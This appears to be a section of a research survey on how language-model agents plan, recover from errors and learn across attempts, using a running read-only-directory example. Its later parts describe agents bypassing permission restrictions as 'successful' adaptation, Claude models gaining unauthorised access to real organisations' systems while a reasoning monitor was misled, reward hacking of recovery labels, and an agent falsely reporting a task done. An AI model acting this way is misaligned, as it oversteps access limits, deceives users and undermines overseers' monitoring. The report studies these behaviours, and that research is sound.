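The same paper tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. On larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. Of 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan, which could not work, for 54. The critics revised their view somewhat in response. In that paper and in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), they described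 the earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as something closer to an approximate reasoner.

Later models have surpassed these results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new and much harder tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had to write the entire plan without tools, and a separate program checked the result. The study also gave the same tasks to classical planners, which are programs that search for plans by following the formal rules. Each planner had 30 minutes per task.

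| Tasks solved (of 360) | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best classical planner. It solved only 14 fewer tasks when random names removed every verbal clue. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight kinds of task as well-known puzzles from their structure, which could help explain why the drop was so small. But on the four kinds it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with normal names, which is hard to explain as recall of particular puzzles. PlanBench itself is now nearly solved. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on four of PlanBench's task sets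 without help.

Kambhampati's point about interacting subgoals has held up better. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to build a tower from target blocks buried in other towers. In the standard version, each target block is in a different tower, so uncovering one never affects another. If d(b) is the number of blocks on top of target block b, and there are m target blocks, the shortest plan has length

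2 · Σ d(b) + 2(m − 1)

because each covering block takes two actions to remove, and each target block after the first takes two to put in place. With three target blocks that have zero, two and three blocks on top of them, this gives 2 · 5 + 2 · 2 = 14 actions.

Gemini found the shortest plan for some problems with more than 100 target blocks, while the classical planners struggled beyond about 25. Bohnet and colleagues then put two target blocks in each tower, so that the subgoals interacted and the order of the moves mattered. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The 21% is puzzling because the paper elsewhere describes the successful plans in the standard version as optimal.

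The study by Huang, Zhang and colleagues also suggests that planning is more than one ability. They gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions and looked for the statistical model that best explained which ones each got right. It was a product of two factors:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Each θ is a model's level of an ability, each b is the level the question requires, and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the probabilities for two abilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the model answers correctly only 18% of the time, because the probabilities are multiplied and strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

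The first ability covers single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second covers the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions could reach the goal. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but barely affected the second. An agent needs both. In our report example, it needs the first to predict that a write to a read-only directory will fail, and the second to realise that no permitted sequence of actions can put the report in /workspace, so it should tell the user.

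These models were fairly small, and their results may not hold for larger ones. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) found that four open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, solved none of its delivery problems, but it did not test any frontier models. Still, a gap between reasoning and planning remains near the frontier. On the puzzles in *MindTopo* (2026), which involve mazes, knots and tangles, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.5% on reasoning tasks and 49.8% on planning tasks, and every other model tested also did worse on planning.

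There is also some evidence of looking ahead inside the models. To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model has to anticipate the next noun. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found internal features that represent this noun before the model writes it, and altering them changed the probability of the right article. Next-token prediction is therefore compatible with looking ahead, though this example involves a single word rather than a sequence of actions.

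Language models can now plan, at least for tasks with complete formal descriptions, but critics are still right that they offer no guarantees. A sound planner produces only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists. Corrêa and colleagues say that language models are neither, which is why they had a program check every plan. Language models also need far more computing power. They run on clusters of specialised chips, while classical planners use a single processor core and often finish in seconds. Outside these tests, most agents have no complete description of what each action requires and does. Without one, even a perfect planner could not have foreseen that /workspace would become read-only.

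### Drifting from the usual path

An agent that can solve a task may still fail it on the next attempt. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, examined 7,003 recorded trajectories in which 22 models attempted 108 office and programming tasks, usually three times each. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Lee compared these attempts to find what the successful ones had in common.

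For each task, Lee defined a usual set of tools C, containing every tool that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. To avoid circularity, the main analysis left out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. If T is the set of tools that a run used, its closeness to the usual path is

A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

Suppose successful runs usually search, read a file, write a file and check it. A run that reads a file, writes a file and sends an email has two tools in common with them, out of five different tools across both, so A = 0.4.

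Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a 5.3-percentage-point higher chance of success. The gap was too small to detect in the first half of a run and became clear only towards the end. Departures also came in clusters. After one call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee concludes that random choices gradually carry an agent away from the solution, and that each departure makes the next more likely.

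The timing would also fit if the failure caused the departure, because an agent may use unusual tools to try to recover once a run has gone wrong. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured factor could lead to both closeness and success, and proposes an experiment to settle the matter. The measure also ignores the order of the calls and their arguments, so a run that writes the wrong text to the wrong file can score a perfect 1.

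The usual path is also not always the right one. In our report example, successful runs from before the directory became read-only would have written the file directly, which no longer works.

Lee estimates that if the third of runs furthest from the usual path were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not test this, and the estimate assumes that a restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. Restarting also doesn't undo what the first run did, such as leaving a half-written file or sending an email.

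## Adapting to feedback within a single task

Delgrange's last claim about language-model agents is that they adapt their decisions to feedback. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents do this and where their attempts to recover fail.

### From an error to a recovery

Recovering from an unexpected result takes four steps: noticing it, diagnosing the cause, revising the approach and checking the outcome.

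In our report example, an agent that recovers well notices that the read-only error conflicts with the permissions message. It looks up the directory's current settings and finds that the whole directory is read-only. A new filename won't help, so the agent saves the report in /tmp. It then reads the file back to check that the text is complete, and tells the user where the report is and why.

In a bad recovery, the agent sends the same command again. It then tries the name report_v2.md and a different writing tool, but both still need a writable directory. After the fifth error, it tells the user that the report is ready. The agent changes its commands in response to the errors, but it never finds their cause.

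Repeating a failed command can be the right response when the fault is temporary. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a harness automatically repeated certain failed calls up to twice. The run recovered whenever this happened after a temporary fault, but that was guaranteed because the researchers had set those faults to clear after one or two failed calls. In all 101 runs where the harness retried after a lasting fault, both retries failed. An agent in a real environment has to work out which kind of fault it faces.

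In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured parts of this process on 259 science tasks where agents could use tools such as molecular simulations and database searches. They examined what the agent did immediately after each of 6,617 errors.

| Measure | Definition | Median across models |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Chance that the next action differs from the failed one | 32.9% |
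| Tuning | Chance that the next call succeeds, if the agent keeps the tool but changes the inputs | 6.6% |
| Switching | Chance that the next call succeeds, if the agent changes to another tool or strategy | 15.3% |
| Loop escape | 1 minus the chance that the agent repeats the failed action exactly and fails again | 35.7% |

The median model therefore repeated the failed action exactly after about two-thirds of errors. Repeating rarely seems to have helped, because loop escape exceeds adaptation only when an exact repeat succeeds, and their medians are less than three points apart.

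These measures cover only the next action, so they are a rough guide to recovery. In the good recovery above, looking up the directory's settings would count as a successful switch, even though the report is still unsaved. An agent that fixes the problem on its second try gets no credit.

Shen and colleagues also tracked how often an agent took a correct action right after a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 40% at steps 2 and 3 to 57% at steps 6 and 7, fell to 9% at steps 8 and 9, and rose to 63% after that. Swings this large may partly reflect small numbers of errors at each stage. The rate for Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low.

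Training on data that included errors and their corrections raised the smaller model's success rate from 23.4% to 30.1%, while training only on runs without errors raised it to 26.6%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones recover from errors more often.

### When a working strategy stops working

An agent's overall success rate is a poor measure of how well it adapts, because most runs may go as expected. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) isolated adaptation by breaking one assumption behind a successful strategy while leaving the task unchanged and solvable. One of their examples is a /workspace directory that becomes read-only.

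They describe a task as an instruction I, an environment E and a grader G, which is a program that checks the result. Each task has three variants:

- **Original:** (I, E, G)
- **Changed:** (I, E′, G), in which the agent has to discover the change for itself
- **Disclosed:** (I_disc, E′, G), in which the instruction states the change but not how to deal with it

If P is the share of attempts that succeed, then

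adaptation gap = P_original − P_changed

share recovered by disclosure = (P_disclosed − P_changed) / (P_original − P_changed)

For example, an agent that solves 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed ones and 81% of the disclosed ones has an adaptation gap of 30 points. Disclosure recovers 21 of those points, or 70% of the gap.

To create the changes, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 attempt each original task eight times. The same model then read the runs, listed the assumptions behind them and built environments in which one assumption no longer held. A changed task stayed in the set only if the old reference solution failed, a new one succeeded, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once in eight further attempts. This filter probably inflates GPT-5.5's results, because it removed every task that GPT-5.5 did not solve. The changes also targeted GPT-5.5's own strategies, which may have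 the opposite effect.

Seven models then attempted 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, five times each. The table shows the success rates on two of the collections, starting with the model that did best on the changed Endless Terminals tasks. The gaps were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Endless Terminals: original | Changed | Gap | Terminal-Bench 2: original | Changed | Gap |
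|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 73.8% | 61.4% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 88.8% | 79.7% | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 66.0% | 54.0% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 75.9% | 46.6% | 29.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 40.0% | 16.6% | 23.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 28.0% | 13.3% | 14.7 |
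| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 21.1% | 6.9% | 14.3 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, including those in the third collection, where the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6%. How well a model did on the original tasks was a poor guide to how well it adapted. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 on the original Endless Terminals tasks but trailed it by almost 13 points on the changed ones.

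The gap alone can mislead, because a model that solves few tasks can't have a large gap. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3's gap is only about two points larger than Kimi-2.6's, but Mistral lost about two-thirds of its successes, while Kimi lost about a sixth.

The scores on the changed tasks are also much better evidence for Delgrange's claim than the ReAct experiments are. The old reference solution failed on every changed task, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided the changed part of the environment, so GPT-5.5 could hardly have succeeded in three-quarters of its attempts without adapting.

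Disclosing the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average on Endless Terminals, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. To check whether agents had mostly failed to notice the change, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the recorded runs and label how far each agent got. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of runs, but they differed in what they did next. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok.

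In one task, the agent had to start a server in the background. The usual command for this is `nohup`, but in the changed environment it failed to launch the server and returned "Operation not permitted". In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another run, the same model kept trying commands that used `nohup` and never got the server working.

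Strong models also made mistakes like this. When GPT-5.5 had to count the log lines containing certain words, its searches returned zero for every word. It treated the zeros as suspicious and repeated the searches, but still reported the zeros. The logs used an unusual text encoding. A run of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini discovered this by inspecting the raw bytes.

In another task, GPT-5.5 built a login service, confirmed that the program file existed and stopped. A setting in the environment prevented the program from starting, so it failed all ten tests. The agent never launched the program, so no error entered its context for it to respond to.

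Weaker models were more likely to retry a failed approach or a slight variation on it. Grok-4.20 did this in 40.7% of the changed runs and GPT-5.5 in 9.8%. After one retry, Grok's next step was another retry 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

Diagnosis was also correlated with success. When GPT-5.5 revised its strategy after a diagnosis, it solved the task 96% of the time, compared with 68% when it revised without one. For Mistral-Large-3, the figures were 57% and 16%. Diagnosis may not have caused the success, because the easier problems may also have been easier to diagnose. The labelling model's input also included whether each run had passed, which may have influenced its labels.

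More reasoning often helped. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on the changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on unmodified tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones. When half of the training tasks were changed versions of the other half, the success rate on new changed tasks reached 29.5%, with no loss on the original tasks.

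Having the model label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying improved this further. A model trained with these labels solved 37.9% of the changed tasks and 64.3% of the original ones, so a gap of 26.4 points remained.

Rewarding these behaviours directly was less useful. One reward scheme gave the model extra credit for trying new fixes after a diagnosis. The share of failures soon followed by an action labelled as diagnosis or revision rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. But the share of calls that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on the changed tasks dropped to 25.1%. The model had learned to produce the rewarded behaviour without getting better at recovering from failures.

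### Solutions that agents found and ignored

An error can force an agent to change its plan, but helpful information is easier to ignore because the original plan still seems to work. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by placing a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment.

Researchers added a script called `solution.sh` to the working directory for tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs. In AppWorld, which consists of everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as managing email, they added a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

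The study counted a solution as discovered when it appeared in the results of a command. It counted an interaction when the agent then ran any command that mentioned the solution, even one that only opened the file to read it. The study tested GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning, with ten attempts per task.

| Benchmark | Runs that discovered the solution | Runs that interacted with it | GPT-OSS-120B's success without and with the solution |
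|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 78.6–81.2% | 37.1–50.3% | 44.5% and 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53.4–98.2% | 5.9–17.4% | 45.9% and 46.9% |
| AppWorld | More than 90% | At most 6.3% | 40.5% and 43.1% |

GPT-OSS-120B saw the AppWorld documentation in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%.

An agent might have good reason to leave a solution alone, since using it could look like cheating and running an unknown script can be dangerous. Singh and colleagues rejected any changed task on which their solver tried to cheat, so behaviour that the other study counts as curiosity could count as misconduct in theirs.

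Caution probably explains some of the ignored solutions, but several results suggest other causes too. Reading a file is fairly safe, yet many agents didn't even do that. On SWE-Bench, agents that had discovered the solution were less likely to interact with it when they also had a file-editing tool, though the tool should make no difference to an agent worried about cheating. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing straight away instead of examining their surroundings. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B followed up 17.7% of its discoveries at low reasoning effort and 45.7% at high effort.

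Engländer and colleagues argue that agents that investigate unexpected findings also perform better in general. Prompts that told agents to explore first raised success on the unmodified benchmarks by 2.57% on average. But the editing tool reduced agents' interaction with the solutions even as it increased their success on the ordinary tasks.

Training can involve a similar trade-off. A model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of them on a single attempt, compared with 34.5% for a model trained on a broader set of terminal tasks. But the AppWorld-trained model interacted with the solutions in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the other model. With ten attempts per task, it solved 65.8% of tasks at least once, compared with 69.0%, perhaps because it tried a narrower range of approaches.

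These results may not apply to the strongest agents. In the study by Singh and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B also adapted poorly, but GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many of the changed Endless Terminals tasks.

### Why a failed call can become more likely

Part of the problem may come from how harnesses record failures. After a failed call, the context contains both the call and the error message. The error should discourage the agent from repeating the call, but the text of the call may encourage it, because language models tend to copy text from their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measures which effect is larger.

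Let C be the context before the call, a the action that fails and e the error message. The corrective gain is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, e)

The two terms are the log-probabilities of writing the same action a before and after the failure enters the context. Recording the failure makes the agent less likely to repeat the action if G is positive, and more likely if G is negative. The logarithms are natural, so G is measured in nats, and an increase of one nat in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

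To separate the two effects, Gumaan also measured the probability of repeating the action after a neutral message n, which acknowledges the call without revealing whether it worked:

copying term = log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C, a, e) − log π(a | C, a, n)

When the two terms are added, log π(a | C, a, n) cancels out, leaving log π(a | C, a, e) − log π(a | C). This is the corrective gain with its sign reversed:

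−G = copying term + meaning term

If the model used the error message as intended, the meaning term would be negative and large enough to outweigh the copying term. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model in the study, the copying term was 11.67 nats and the meaning term was 2.24. G was therefore −13.91, and the error message made repetition slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests this is because explaining an error often involves naming the tool and its arguments again.

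The study covered six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars, G was negative for all six models and averaged −17.38 nats. That is about −1.03 nats per token of the action, equivalent to making each token about 2.8 times as likely. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect.

Three of the models also tried to repair Python programs, and G was again about −1 nat per token. Here the error messages did discourage repetition a little, but the copying term was far larger.

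Copying also makes similar calls more likely, including the correct one, which often differs from the failed call by one argument. Gumaan found that the correct call gained 4.30 nats on average, but the failed call gained 13.12 nats more. Among four candidate actions, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

When the software always picked the most probable token, the models never produced the failed call before the failure was recorded, but produced it in 19% of cases afterwards. This rate ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two others.

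Better error messages did little to stop agents from repeating a failed call. Adding a corrective hint changed the log-probability of repeating the call by −0.20 nats, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls changed it by +0.07. Neither result was clearly different from zero. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong reduced the log-probability by 13.22 nats.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions on 24 tasks and compared several ways of handling failures.

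| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 42% | 31% |
| Keep both and add an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| Replace the call with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Keep both and block the same call during decoding | 42% | 8% |
| Delete the call and the error | 33% | 80% |

Deleting the failed attempt from the context made repetition much worse. This restored the earlier context, and because the software always chose the most probable token, it produced the same call again. Gumaan included this option because *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) treats failed attempts left in the context as contamination.

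Reducing repetition did not increase the number of tasks solved. In one run with blocking, the model repeated its faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. About 18% of the model's actions were ordinary sentences where the harness expected a tool call, which no change to the record of failures would fix.

### Repetition in larger models

A model with 1.7 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, so these results may not apply to frontier agents. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family that Gumaan compared. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan warns against using this estimate as a prediction, and the study doesn't establish whether corrective gain is negative in large models.

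Other studies measured how often larger agents get stuck in loops. This is less direct evidence of copying, because an agent can loop for other reasons. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), which tested an agent on a mechanical puzzle, points out that a failed attempt to move a part leaves the puzzle unchanged. The agent receives the same observation again, which gives it no new reason to choose a different action.

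Larger models generally loop less. In *TIDE* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a loop rate of 32.0% in a simple navigation game, while the largest models, from the DeepSeek and Gemini families, hardly looped in any of the five environments. Singh and colleagues' retry rates also suggest that frontier models rarely get stuck after an error, although GPT-5.4-mini followed one retry with another half the time.

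Large models can still get stuck in loops on difficult tasks. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tested agents on planning routes through a network of linked knowledge. On the easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro looped 13% of the time and recovered from 62% of those loops. On the medium tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time and recovered in only 29% and 17% of cases, respectively. A loop in this benchmark means returning to an earlier place rather than repeating a failed call, so it may reflect poor planning more than copying.

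Training can reduce repetition. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation. It trained Qwen3-8B on better actions that the model had found later in the same runs, which cut its loop rate on a set of coding tasks from 57.3% to 6.1%. Penalising repeated calls during reinforcement learning cut the rate only to 15.0%. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that newer models have overcome many older forms of looping, but that reasoning models can still loop, for instance by avoiding a correct action that looks hard.

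### Recovering in the wrong way

An agent can complete all four steps of a recovery and still do something it shouldn't. Singh and colleagues count restoring write access to /workspace as a successful adaptation. In the server task, the successful agent received a message that the operation was not permitted and worked around the restriction. In another task, the agent repaired Python's package installer by removing a system-wide setting that stopped the installer from searching for packages.

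These solutions were reasonable in a test environment, where each obstacle was an artificial fault, but on a company's computer an administrator might have put the same obstacle there for security. A grader that checks only the finished task would reward the agent in both cases, and training based on that grader would reinforce the behaviour. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that completing a task can involve breaking operational rules, and suggest building environments that test whether agents respect access boundaries.

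Incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how serious this can become. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case and published a more detailed assessment of the first three.

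The models took part in security exercises. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so the models had many chances to detect that they were dealing with real systems.

Anthropic first said that the models seemed to have believed everything was simulated. It later concluded that this explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and identified two problems in their behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

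The strongest evidence of bias came from a test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the run, when it was already pursuing the task.

Anthropic also edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted the model from points within the incident. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved almost the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

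An internal research model behaved somewhat better. It spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a copy of the whole internet. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually continued, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercises. The company considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack and additional safeguards are active. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It is therefore unclear how they would behave in a real one.

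These findings also give researchers reason to be cautious about an agent's written reasoning, since an agent may write a convincing diagnosis that doesn't explain its next action. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads this reasoning to detect dangerous behaviour, accepted the model's explanation that nothing was real and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The labels in the study by Singh and colleagues have a similar weakness because they rely partly on what agents write about a problem.

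Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead with the attack much less often. In our report example, the agent learns from the error message only that /workspace is read-only. An administrator could add a note that the restriction is deliberate, which might stop the agent from treating it as a fault to fix.

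## Learning from one attempt to the next

When a run ends, the agent normally loses its context, and the next run starts from the same weights and instructions. If the agent in our report example discovers on Monday that /workspace is read-only, it will have to discover this again on Tuesday unless something carries over.

Experience can carry over in three ways. The harness can put notes about the earlier attempt into the new context, such as a reminder to save in /tmp. It can keep a larger store of lessons, old trajectories or working scripts, and look up the relevant ones for each task. Or developers can train the model on its earlier attempts, which changes the weights. If θ stands for the weights and m for the text that the harness adds, the first action of the new run is

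a_1 ~ π_θ(· | C_1, m)

Notes and stores change m, while training changes the weights θ. Anyone can read and delete a bad note, but a change to the weights can affect every later task and is much harder to inspect.

### Reflexion and self-correction

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built the best-known early system for learning from notes. It works in a cycle:

1. An agent attempts the task. In the household game ALFWorld, this was a ReAct agent.
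2. An evaluator judges the attempt. One version used a simple rule, which stopped the agent if it kept repeating an action with the same response or took more than 30 actions.
3. After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory and the verdict, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
4. The harness adds the reflection to a memory that holds at most the last three, resets the environment and starts again.

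The agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 trials. A plain ReAct agent that also retried after failures stopped improving after six or seven trials, so extra attempts alone did not explain the result. On HotpotQA questions, however, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, which users usually don't have when they need an agent.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models without such help. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the correct answer to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

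| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Two rounds, no outside signal | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Some arithmetic shows why revision is risky. If a model gets a share A of its answers right, then spoils a share s of those and repairs a share r of the wrong ones, its new accuracy is

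A(1 − s) + (1 − A)r

At 95.5% accuracy, GPT-4 has about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so revision helps only if r, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is more than 21 times s, the share of right answers it makes wrong. Stopping revision once an answer is correct sets s to zero, so accuracy can't fall.

Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier gains came from unfair comparisons. On school maths problems, debate between several copies of a model scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

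Later work has not overturned the main result. *AhaPro* (2026) still describes self-correction without external feedback as unreliable, although developers can now use reinforcement learning to train models to do it better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites evidence that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors because their remaining errors are deeper. Coding agents are better placed than these chat models because compilers and tests provide external feedback. But successfully writing a report to /tmp does not show whether the report is good.

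### Notes compared with plain retries

An agent can succeed on a second attempt by luck, so the benefit of notes has to be measured against a retry without them. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, using 75 real bugs in Python projects. GPT-5.4-mini failed on 181 of 449 first attempts. It then retried each failed attempt from the original files under five conditions: with no memory, with the transcript of the failed attempt, with a lesson it had written from that transcript, with an automatic digest of the test errors, and with both the lesson and the digest.

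Plain retries fixed 29.8% of the failures. The four kinds of memory added between 5.5 and 9.9 percentage points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The lesson, the kind of note Reflexion stores, did no better than the transcript it summarised and required an extra model call. Some of the gains also shrank when Ye and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites, because agents that had seen the earlier test output failed other tests more often.

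Whether a retry worked depended much more on the particular failure than on the choice of memory. In 63 cases none of the five retries worked, and in 17 cases all of them did. A study this size could easily miss a modest benefit from written lessons, but it gives little support to the idea that they are a special kind of learning.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar result. An agent that revised its memory between four attempts at each task solved 53 of 87 tasks, 26.4 percentage points more than a baseline with one attempt. But four attempts without revising the memory brought nearly the same gain. The agent that revised its memory was only 2.3 points ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

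### Retrying with the failure still in the context

A record of the failure could also make the next attempt worse. Gumaan's negative corrective gain, the tendency of small models to repeat a call they have just seen fail, is one possible reason. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang models the cost for a task of T steps, all of which must succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability ε₁ once the context contains a failed attempt. The chances of completing the task in one attempt are therefore

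p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T in a clean context, and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T after a failure

and the chance of success within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀) · [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang applied the formula to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified on one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, three would be enough for 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6% of tasks. To get 81.2% from the formula, p₁ has to be 0.113:

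0.761 + 0.239 · (1 − 0.887²) = 0.812

On this account, contamination cuts the benefit of the two extra attempts from 22.5 points to 5.1. If each task takes eight steps, the error rate per step rises from 3.4% to 23.9%.

Yang chose p₁ to reproduce this one result, so the close fit is not evidence for the model. Differences in task difficulty could produce the same pattern, since the tasks an agent fails once tend to be the hard ones. In an example from Yang's paper, USEagent started each attempt afresh and solved 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts, although independent attempts would have solved 86.7%.

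The data from Ye and colleagues support the same conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on about 60% of first attempts but only 30% of plain retries, even though the context contained nothing from the failed attempt. Adding the transcript raised the success rate slightly. Contamination may well explain part of Verdent's shortfall, but these figures can't show how much. Yang's advice to always clear the context before retrying follows from the assumption that ε₁ is larger than ε₀, which may not hold for every agent.

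### Stores of lessons and skills

Larger stores are meant to help with new tasks as well as repeated ones. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) lists executable skills, workflows and reflections among the things agents keep in them. In our report example, a skill might be a script that checks whether a directory is writable before saving to it.

An agent may improve over a series of tasks for reasons unrelated to its stored experience. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends comparing performance on matched tasks with the stored experience kept and with it reset. *DAEDALUS* (2026), which builds its memory from tasks it generates for itself, beat the same agent without memory by 15.9 points on AppWorld, 10.0 on τ²-bench and 4.3 on AutomationBench. Three competing methods sometimes did worse than having no memory.

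The form in which an agent stores its experience also matters. In *Memory Tax* (2026), a small Qwen model could do better on web tasks with distilled strategies than with the most similar past trajectories. On tool-use tasks, several of the more elaborate methods did worse than simply retrieving those trajectories.

Lessons can also go out of date. Advice to save reports in /tmp becomes unhelpful once the administrator makes /workspace writable again. Before reusing a lesson, some systems test it by replaying old tasks, but this takes extra runs and is often impossible after the environment has changed.

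### Training on the agent's own attempts

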